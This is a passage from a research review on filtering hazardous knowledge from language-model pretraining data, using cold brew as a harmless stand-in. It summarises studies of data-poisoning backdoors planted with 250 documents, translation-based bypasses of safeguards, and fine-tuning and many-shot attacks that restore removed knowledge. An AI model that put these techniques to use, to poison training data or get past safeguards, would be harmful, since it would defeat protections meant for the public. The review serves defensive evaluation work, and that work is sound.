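| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases, before training | New styles, before training | New styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 50.0% | 58.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 75.0% | 84.9% | 27.3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
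| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 18.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 54.6% | 25.0% |

All six models improved, so the training taught them more than the particular paraphrases they saw. But between a sixth and over a third of the answers still flipped. Among confidently safe answers in the new styles, flips became *more* common for three of the six models, which would make a pretraining filter remove more harmless pages. Many of the percentages match simple fractions (58.3% is 7/12), so some groups may have contained only a dozen or so answers. The answers were also short and about hate speech, while a web page of instructions gives a classifier more evidence.

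### Translation

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, reports that a classifier trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. In an early attempt to fix this, only the harmful training examples were translated. The classifier then learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The remedy was to balance harmful and harmless examples in every language. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier was also trained only on English, so it would probably have similar trouble with other languages.

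More exact numbers are available for chat models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe requests into low-resource languages, those with little training data, raised the rate at which they bypassed one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Newer tests show a less uniform pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Both results measure whether a chat model complies with a request, so they are only a rough guide to how many translated pages a text classifier would miss.

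A developer can't collect examples in every language, but a classifier trained on some languages may also work on others. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used an encoder pretrained on text in 100 languages. They translated the same prompts into all 100, averaged the embeddings for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. They trained their classifier on 13 languages chosen from these groups and tested it on 11 others, including Icelandic, Hausa and Georgian.

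Bansal and Mishra, who work for a company that sells AI security, report that the classifier generalises well to languages it wasn't trained on. Their design is worth copying, but it has two weaknesses as a test of a pretraining filter. They chose the training languages to represent the groups that the test languages belong to, so the results are weaker evidence for languages with no close relative in the training set. And both the training and the test texts in other languages were machine translations, which tend to follow the original's structure, while text first written in those languages may not.

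### A test with whole styles held out

These results suggest how to test a filter on a harmless procedure. For cold brew, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several hundred recipes, along with harmless pages on related subjects, such as hot coffee and the coffee trade.
2. Have people and language models rewrite *both* kinds of page in many styles and languages. If only the recipes get new styles, the filter may learn to flag the style.
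3. Divide the styles and languages into three groups. Keep all versions of a page on the same side of the split between training and test pages.
4. Build each filter with the first group, then measure its recall on all three.
5. Add examples from the second group and rebuild the filters.
6. Measure recall again on unused pages from the second group and on the third group, which nobody has used for building or tuning.

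Each comparison should hold constant the share of harmless pages that the filter flags. Otherwise a rebuilt filter could raise its recall just by flagging more pages of every kind, much as the guard models became consistent by calling everything safe.

Here is what the results might look like, with invented numbers:

| Filter | Recall, first group | Second group, before and after | Third group, before and after |
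|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 96% | 40% → 88% | 42% → 46% |
| Document classifier | 95% | 70% → 94% | 70% → 80% |
| Embedding search | 90% | 78% → 92% | 77% → 81% |
| Action index | 82% | 72% → 84% | 71% → 76% |

The word list gains 48 points on the second group because the developer has added that group's vocabulary, but only 4 on the third. The classifier gains 24 points on the second group and 10 on the third, so some of what it learned carries over to new styles. A developer who looked only at the second group would think the word list nearly matched the classifier.

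The number of styles matters more than the number of pages. With 200 recipes in one style, a measured recall of 80% is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. But if recall varies a lot between styles, results from five styles are a poor guide to recall on a sixth, however many pages each contains. The developer should also report the lowest recall for any style, because someone deliberately rewording a recipe would exploit that style.

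### Does disguised text teach less?

A text strange enough to evade the filter might also be too strange for the model to learn from. A model learns by predicting text, and a heavily disguised recipe has little in common with the questions users will later ask.

The evidence suggests that ordinary rewording does not stop models from learning the content. In experiments by Yang, Spiesberger and their colleagues, models learned a great deal from rephrased test questions. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned particular responses to particular prompts from specially constructed training text that never included them.

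The evidence on heavier disguise is indirect. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No document named the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The model then did better than baseline at identifying the place as Paris and answering questions about its country and food. The training used about 5,000 documents per city to convey a fact that fits in one sentence, "City 50337 is Paris". Indirect text may teach less per document, but the researchers didn't look for the smallest number of documents that works, so the size of the difference is unknown.

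*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers some further support for the hope. In its experiments, models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable than from unreliable ones. Models might learn less from a page that reads like nonsense for similar reasons, although the experiments didn't involve disguised text.

The filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so it may miss disguised text that the model can still understand easily. Rathi and Radford used labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they warn that such a gap in capability gets harder to find as models grow. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to label their data. They would be unwise to assume that disguised text is harmless until someone tests it directly, for example by comparing how many plain and how many disguised recipes for an invented drink a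 model must be trained on before it can explain how to make the drink.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues measured how few documents can implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the ordinary training text, each with gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

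For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. A second behaviour, switching from English to German, also depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data.

This result is a reason to count a filter's misses in documents rather than as a proportion. The imaginary filter that let 500 cold-brew recipes through missed only one page in two million, but 500 is twice the number that was enough here.

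Teaching a model a procedure may take a different number of documents than planting a backdoor, so 250 recipes might not teach it to make cold brew, and 100 might not be safe. The backdoor is one simple association, repeated in every planted document, with a trigger that has no other meaning. A procedure has several steps, materials and conditions, and the model has to give them in answer to questions worded in many ways. The pages a filter misses may also cover many procedures, with only a few pages on each. But a model may already know most of the steps and need to learn only one detail. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more documents, and whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

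*No Safe Dose*, the study of image generators, found the opposite pattern, with the share of unsafe images mattering more than the count. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to unsafe output for 20.6% of prompts when mixed into about 8 million images, and for 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. The other study tested a single response to a rare trigger, while *No Safe Dose* measured the overall rate of unsafe output, mostly under prompts meant to provoke it, and learning a procedure could resemble either.

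### When every page is harmless

Suppose a filter removes every cold-brew recipe and nothing else. The corpus still has a page on grinding coffee for a French press, one on steeping tea in cold water overnight, and one on straining almond milk. None of these is a cold-brew recipe, but a model that combines them could still explain how to make cold brew.

Knowledge spread over many texts is harder to detect than the recipe split over two pages. With the recipe, a program could detect that "part two" continues "part one" and join them before classifying. Texts written independently don't refer to each other, and joining them at random would produce too many combinations to check.

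*Connecting the Dots* shows that models can draw some conclusions from scattered text. In its other experiments, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, and wrote down a simple mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. But the models failed on some functions, and the researchers call the ability unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complex structures. The Paris result is also less alarming because the model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. To work out an unknown procedure, a model would have to construct something it had never seen described.

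Other experiments suggest that models are bad at combining facts from memory. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about people, such as who somebody's closest friend is and when that friend was born. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but failed when a question required two. Training on examples of combined facts helped, but only for people who had appeared in such examples. One possible explanation from earlier work, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that the model often retrieves the linking fact, here the friend's name, but its later layers fail to use it.

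*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested much larger models, including versions of DeepSeek and Kimi, on chains of facts that they could recall individually. The models answered 37–64% of questions correctly when the chain had two facts, and at most 12% when it had four or more. These results are roughly what a 50% chance of success at each link after the first would produce (50% for two facts, 12.5% for four). A procedure assembled this way from many pages would usually be wrong.

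The models in *ImplicitHop* had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the same kind of facts were in the prompt, accuracy was at least 94% for chains of up to three. A model that reasons in writing can recall and write down one fact at a time, then combine them as if they had been in the prompt. The weakness in combining facts from memory therefore gives little protection against models that reason at length. Rathi and Radford see one benefit in long written reasoning, which is that it gives a monitoring system more to examine. That helps a company that runs the model itself, but not one that releases the parameters for anyone to download.

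The image study offers some evidence from an actual filter. Its researchers took a collection already filtered with one classifier and removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, which was 14.7% of the collection. A model trained on the remaining images still produced unsafe images for 13.6% of prompts, compared with 16.6% before the stricter filtering. Missed images are unlikely to explain this, since a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original collection. The researchers suspect that the model composes unsafe images from parts of safe ones.

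This may be partly right, but the experiment doesn't isolate composition. The generator used a separate text encoder already trained on other data, and replacing it with one designed for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. With ordinary prompts, the rate was only about 1%. Composition is also easier for images, because a picture can be violent without being accurate, while a recipe with the wrong quantities or steps in the wrong order may not work.

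*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open question whether, in practical settings, dangerous capabilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved. The review calls for experiments on how much harmless text this would take, of what quality, and how the answer changes with scale. It also notes that filtering seems to work more durably when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a niche topic. One reason could be that removing only a niche topic leaves the neighbouring knowledge from which a model might reconstruct it.

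A developer can respond by also removing some neighbouring pages, as Li and colleagues proposed with their yellow level. This makes reconstruction harder but raises the dual-use problem. There is also no obvious place to stop, although no developer would remove every page that mentions something as ordinary as cold water.

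## Removing the text and testing the trained model

Once a filter flags a cold-brew recipe, the developer has to decide how much of the surrounding text to delete. After training, the developer also has to find out whether the model knows less than it would have without the filter. A low test score alone doesn't show this, because a weak model scores low on everything.

### Deleting pages, passages or tokens

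The café's blog page from the section on classifiers has a recipe in one of its four chunks. Deleting the page removes the whole recipe but also three harmless chunks. Deleting only the flagged chunk keeps those three but leaves any step that runs over into the next chunk. Deleting single tokens keeps the most text but relies most on accurate labels.

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. deleted whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared deleting documents with two ways of filtering tokens, but did not test deleting passages.

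Both token methods change what the model practises. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens out of the loss that training tries to reduce:

loss = − sum of log p(token | earlier tokens), over the unflagged tokens only

The model still reads the flagged tokens but gets no practice in predicting them. Token replacement also leaves them out of the loss, and it swaps each one for a placeholder so that the model never reads it. Suppose a classifier flags the first six words of "Steep the grounds for twelve hours, then call your mother":

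| Method | What the model reads before "call" | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Steep the grounds for twelve hours, then | Every word |
| Loss masking | Steep the grounds for twelve hours, then | "then call your mother" |
| Token replacement | Six placeholders, then | "then call your mother" |

Loss masking keeps the context readable, but Rathi and Radford warn that a model may still form useful internal representations of the flagged words, since it uses them to predict what comes next. Token replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the context.

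A token classifier has to consider the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. An ordinary language model reads only from left to right, so Rathi and Radford trained two small models, one for each direction, combined their representations of each token, and fitted a simple classifier to the result. Larger versions of the two models raised the classifier's F1 score slightly, to 0.894. A document classifier built on the same models scored 0.941, though filtering documents worked less well than filtering tokens. The higher score suggests that judging a page is easier than judging a word, although the two classifiers used different labels.

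### What the filter did to medicine and biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For models with 521 million parameters, they varied the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50%. At every level of medical ability lost, models trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering.

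They also measured a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute, the slowdown is 10. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods, and for the largest models it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token replacement.

These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 makes a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with 330 million parameters (1.8 billion / √30). A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 21 million parameters. That is a third the size of their smallest model, so the exact slowdown seems to depend on extrapolating the trend.

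Loss on medical text is a slightly unfair measure because loss masking directly affects it, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on exam questions. All the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science.

The difference between token filtering and document filtering was clearer on open-ended questions than on exams. On common health questions, token filtering reduced the correctness of answers by a factor of 10 or more, while document filtering reduced it less. One filtered model output the false claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

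### Training the same model twice

The decisive test of a filter is to train two models that differ only in whether the developer filtered their data. Both need the same design and the same amount of training, because otherwise the filtered model might do worse just from training on less text. For this reason, Chen and colleagues replaced the documents they removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models twice on some of the remaining text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

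Chen and colleagues tested their pairs on WMDP questions about several kinds of weapons. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores for prose, code, natural science and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Mathematics results were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

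O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and used two versions of the WMDP biology test. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees all four answers and picks one. In the fill-in version, it never sees them together, and a program checks which answer the model finds most probable after correcting for length. The table compares the unfiltered model with the one filtered by the word list alone:

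| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction in the part above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | All of it |

This filter lowered the average on the four general tests mentioned earlier by only about half a percentage point.

The multiple-choice version has 868 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. A fall of 7.6 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The four filters that O'Brien and colleagues compared gave scores between 34.0% and 36.8%, which are too close to rank the filters reliably. The sampling error also does not include differences between training runs.

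A paired test also costs more as models grow. A second *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $31,000 at the prices assumed earlier, but hardly any company would train its largest model twice. A company can instead test the filter on a smaller pair of models and hope that the result carries over. Rathi and Radford's trend is encouraging here, although their largest model was small by current standards.

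### Why multiple-choice scores say little about procedures

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. For their multiple-choice version, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the fill-in version, they kept 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options. Both changes make guessing harder, but some shortcuts may remain.

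An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that a model's test score can rise without any gain in correct knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers, expecting scores to fall further. The scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

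Even a perfect test of facts would miss much of what makes a procedure work. A model that can pick "twelve hours" from a list of steeping times for cold brew may still be unable to write the recipe, because that requires producing the right steps in the right order without seeing any options. Another model may get the question wrong but write "leave it overnight" in its recipe, which works just as well.

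Multiple-choice scores on individual facts could understate how much a filter reduces a model's ability to give a complete procedure. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole procedure right 33% of the time (0.8^5). If filtering lowers the 80% to 60%, the 33% falls to 8%. But the scores don't measure how much a user can make up for the model's errors by asking several times, comparing the answers and correcting bad steps by trial and error, so a model that rarely gets everything right may still be useful.

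The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes harder tests of Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. Some questions list four to ten statements, and the model must select every true one and no false ones, so a random guess is right at most one time in 16. Reflection also used free-form research problems and tasks that the model carries out with software tools. The report cautions that scores on its molecular biology test do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow. Reflection ran all these tests on the finished model and does not compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

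The open-ended health questions that Rathi and Radford used are closer to the test a procedure filter needs, because the model has to produce the answer itself. A developer could go further by filtering a harmless procedure, such as making cold brew, out of one model's training data but not another's. The developer could then ask both models for a recipe and have people check whether someone could make the drink from it. The critical-failure judge that Chang and colleagues built could do some of the checking.

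### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on dangerous text. To test their models against this adversarial fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues trained them on two passes through the WMDP forget set, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it better than any other model they tested. They estimate that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best earlier defences.

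The main alternative was circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. On the multiple-choice test, it did slightly better than filtering when the model was left unaltered. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective, while the same training had no effect on the filtered models' scores. A developer who compared only the original scores might therefore choose the less durable defence.

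Filtering also had weaknesses. It was less effective than circuit breaking against prompts containing 16 worked examples of dangerous questions. Attacks that directly altered the model's activations were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but failed on the fill-in test. Combining the two defences gave the best results overall.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly 0.2% of the GPU-hours used to train the model. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think good data may be the real obstacle, since expert-made collections such as WMDP are expensive. That seems plausible for an amateur, but less so for a group with its own experts or a ready-made collection of papers. The researchers also point out that another attack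 might work better than theirs, so their results are only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning a model needed before it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on unwanted text towards random values. For their largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token replacement took 13 times as many.

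In a similar test, *DETER* undid document filtering in a model with about a billion parameters using only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, roughly 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used without undoing theirs. Much of this gap is probably due to the different measures, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts. The two studies also used different subjects, filters and model sizes. A claim that a model "resists 300 million tokens" therefore means little unless the developer also names the test.

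### Dangerous text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models trained on filtered data use dangerous text in the prompt. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper from the forget set. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstract, but every defence failed when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

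One reply is that a person who already has the instructions gains little from the model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people could use without a model. This reply is good when the person has a complete recipe in plain language. It is weaker when they have a difficult paper, because the model might explain the terms, fill in missing steps or help when something goes wrong. It is weaker still if the model can search the web itself and combine several sources.

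A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also screen prompts and search results for dangerous text. Rathi and Radford therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Users of an open-weight model can switch this screening off, so dangerous text in prompts and search results is hardest to block in the models that most need filtering.

### What happens to useful science

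The measured damage to neighbouring subjects is small. Rathi and Radford's models scored slightly lower in biology, and Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in natural science at the threshold they chose. But the tests may not cover the subjects most at risk. O'Brien and colleagues reported two subsets of the general test MMLU, one without biology and one made up of high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these subjects overlap with the dangerous questions.

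This choice makes sense if the aim is to separate wanted from unwanted knowledge, but a filter is most likely to remove something useful where the two overlap. College-level questions wouldn't show whether the model had become less helpful to a vaccine researcher, for example. A developer could find out by asking specialists in the overlapping fields to test both models in a pair with their own questions.

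Deleting tokens instead of whole documents does less damage, but it can't solve the dual-use problem. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

### When filtering backfires

Removing toxic text has sometimes made models less safe. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind WMDP). In both, after the same safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

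O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models that Maini and colleagues had trained. The filtered versions weren't consistently better at resisting fine-tuning, and prompts full of examples could still draw harmful answers out of them.

They explain this by the distinction, mentioned at the start, between precise knowledge and general tendencies, or propensities. A model could put together an insult from ordinary words without ever having read one, but it would have no such easy way to work out that cold brew steeps for twelve hours if it had never read about cold brew.

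An experiment by Rathi and Radford supports this explanation. They taught their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with token replacement refused medical questions twice as often as the one trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. So it did not need medical knowledge to learn when to refuse. They think it only had to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones, whereas a toxic sentence may consist entirely of familiar words.

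Filtering had two drawbacks. The model trained with document filtering generalised badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease when both had been removed, so a developer who removes both might find it hard to make the model refuse questions about only one.

The distinction is still a hypothesis, since it rests on comparing studies that used different models, data and attacks. Filtering also does not always work on knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in which it was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter.

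Filtering dangerous procedures out of pretraining data can keep a model from memorizing the steps, but it can't make the model refuse to help someone who supplies them. A developer probably has to deal with both problems.

### Confining or suppressing knowledge during training

Even a perfect filter would permanently set what the model can do, and in practice filters miss documents. Two newer methods use the flagged text during training instead of only deleting it.

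Anthropic and the company AE Studio developed GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which stores dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. It builds on gradient routing, a way of controlling which parts of a network learn from which text. GRAM works as follows:

1. The developers add extra neurons to every layer and divide them into modules, one for each dangerous subject.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way.
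3. When it trains on a text labelled as virology, it can use everything it knows to make predictions, but only the virology module changes.
4. After training, the developers delete the module or leave it in for trusted users.

With four subjects, one training run gives 16 versions of the model (2^4), whereas filtering would require a separate run for each. Anthropic reports that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deletion also resisted later fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. However, these results measure how well the models predict text. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model, and the method gives no extra protection to open-weight models released with the modules in place.

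DETER combines filtering with active suppression. Its researchers ranked documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the corpus. Every 50 training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the model to predict them *worse*. At the largest size, about a billion parameters, they compared how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model's predictions:

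| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token replacement | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest, with little damage to general text prediction. But the attack succeeded every time, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens. On medical exam questions, the model trained with token replacement had caught up with the DETER model by the end of the attack.

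The same experiments show again that a test before fine-tuning can be misleading about how hard a model is to retrain. The researchers compared two versions of DETER that differed in how the training algorithm kept track of past adjustments. In their smallest models, before fine-tuning, one version raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 and the other by only 0.47, yet both took about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone. The version that raised the loss more also did much more damage to the model's performance on biology.

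Both methods might also cope better with dangerous documents that a classifier misses:

| Method | Flagged documents | Missed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The model never reads them | The model learns from them normally |
| GRAM | Only a removable module learns from them | The whole model may learn from them, unless the module takes up part of the knowledge |
| DETER | The model never learns from them normally, and training suppresses the most dangerous ones | The model learns from them, but suppression may undo some of this |

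Rathi and Radford say that gradient routing could tolerate bad labels, because a model could in principle learn to sort text on its own. For example, a virology module trained on labelled documents might also respond to an unlabelled one and absorb some of its content. Anthropic's post reports no test of this for GRAM.

Suppressing one set of medical documents with DETER also made the models worse at medical papers and exam questions from other sources, which is some indirect evidence that the effect spreads beyond the documents used. It may not reach kinds of text the classifier never recognises. Suppression also makes false positives more damaging, because it can train the model against harmless knowledge instead of just withholding it.

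### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom check how well a company's filter works. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they measured success. Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents released with a model, often omit the amount of data filtered and the computing used to do it. These omissions make it hard to explain why filtering failed for gpt-oss but worked in *Deep Ignorance*.

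Reflection's report on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, is a recent example. It describes safety training after pretraining in great detail. For instance, it says that safety examples made up 1.6% of one dataset and that a later stage used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. It covers pretraining filters in a single paragraph without any numbers, though it says that filters for individual harms are still to come.

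Chen and colleagues disclose much more about their experiments, including their classifiers, a threshold and the scores with error margins, but they describe the model's size only as "medium". O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, so others can repeat the attacks. They withheld only the documents they had removed.

To judge a filter, an outsider would need at least the following:

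| What to report | What could stay hidden without it |
|---|---|
| The definition, and who labelled the examples | The filter may target a whole subject, or miss instructions altogether |
| Share of documents and tokens removed at each stage, with thresholds | A filter that removed almost nothing would look like a thorough one |
| Recall on planted documents in unfamiliar styles and languages, and the results of checking unflagged pages | The filter may catch only the wording of its training examples |
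| Scores of two equal models with and without the filter, with the chance level and error margins | A low score may come from a weak model |
| A test in which both models write out procedures | A model that fails fact questions may still give usable steps |
| Results in the subjects closest to the target | General averages can conceal damage to a small field |
| The text, number of tokens and test used in fine-tuning attacks | "Tamper-resistant" could refer to a few minutes of training |
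| Scores with dangerous text in the prompt | Readers may think that the filter covers this case |

Most of this information is numerical and would do little to help someone get text past the filter. The definition's details, the word lists and the removed documents are more sensitive. A developer could show those to an independent auditor, who would pick random samples of removed and kept pages, label them without seeing the filter's decisions, and publish only the error rates.
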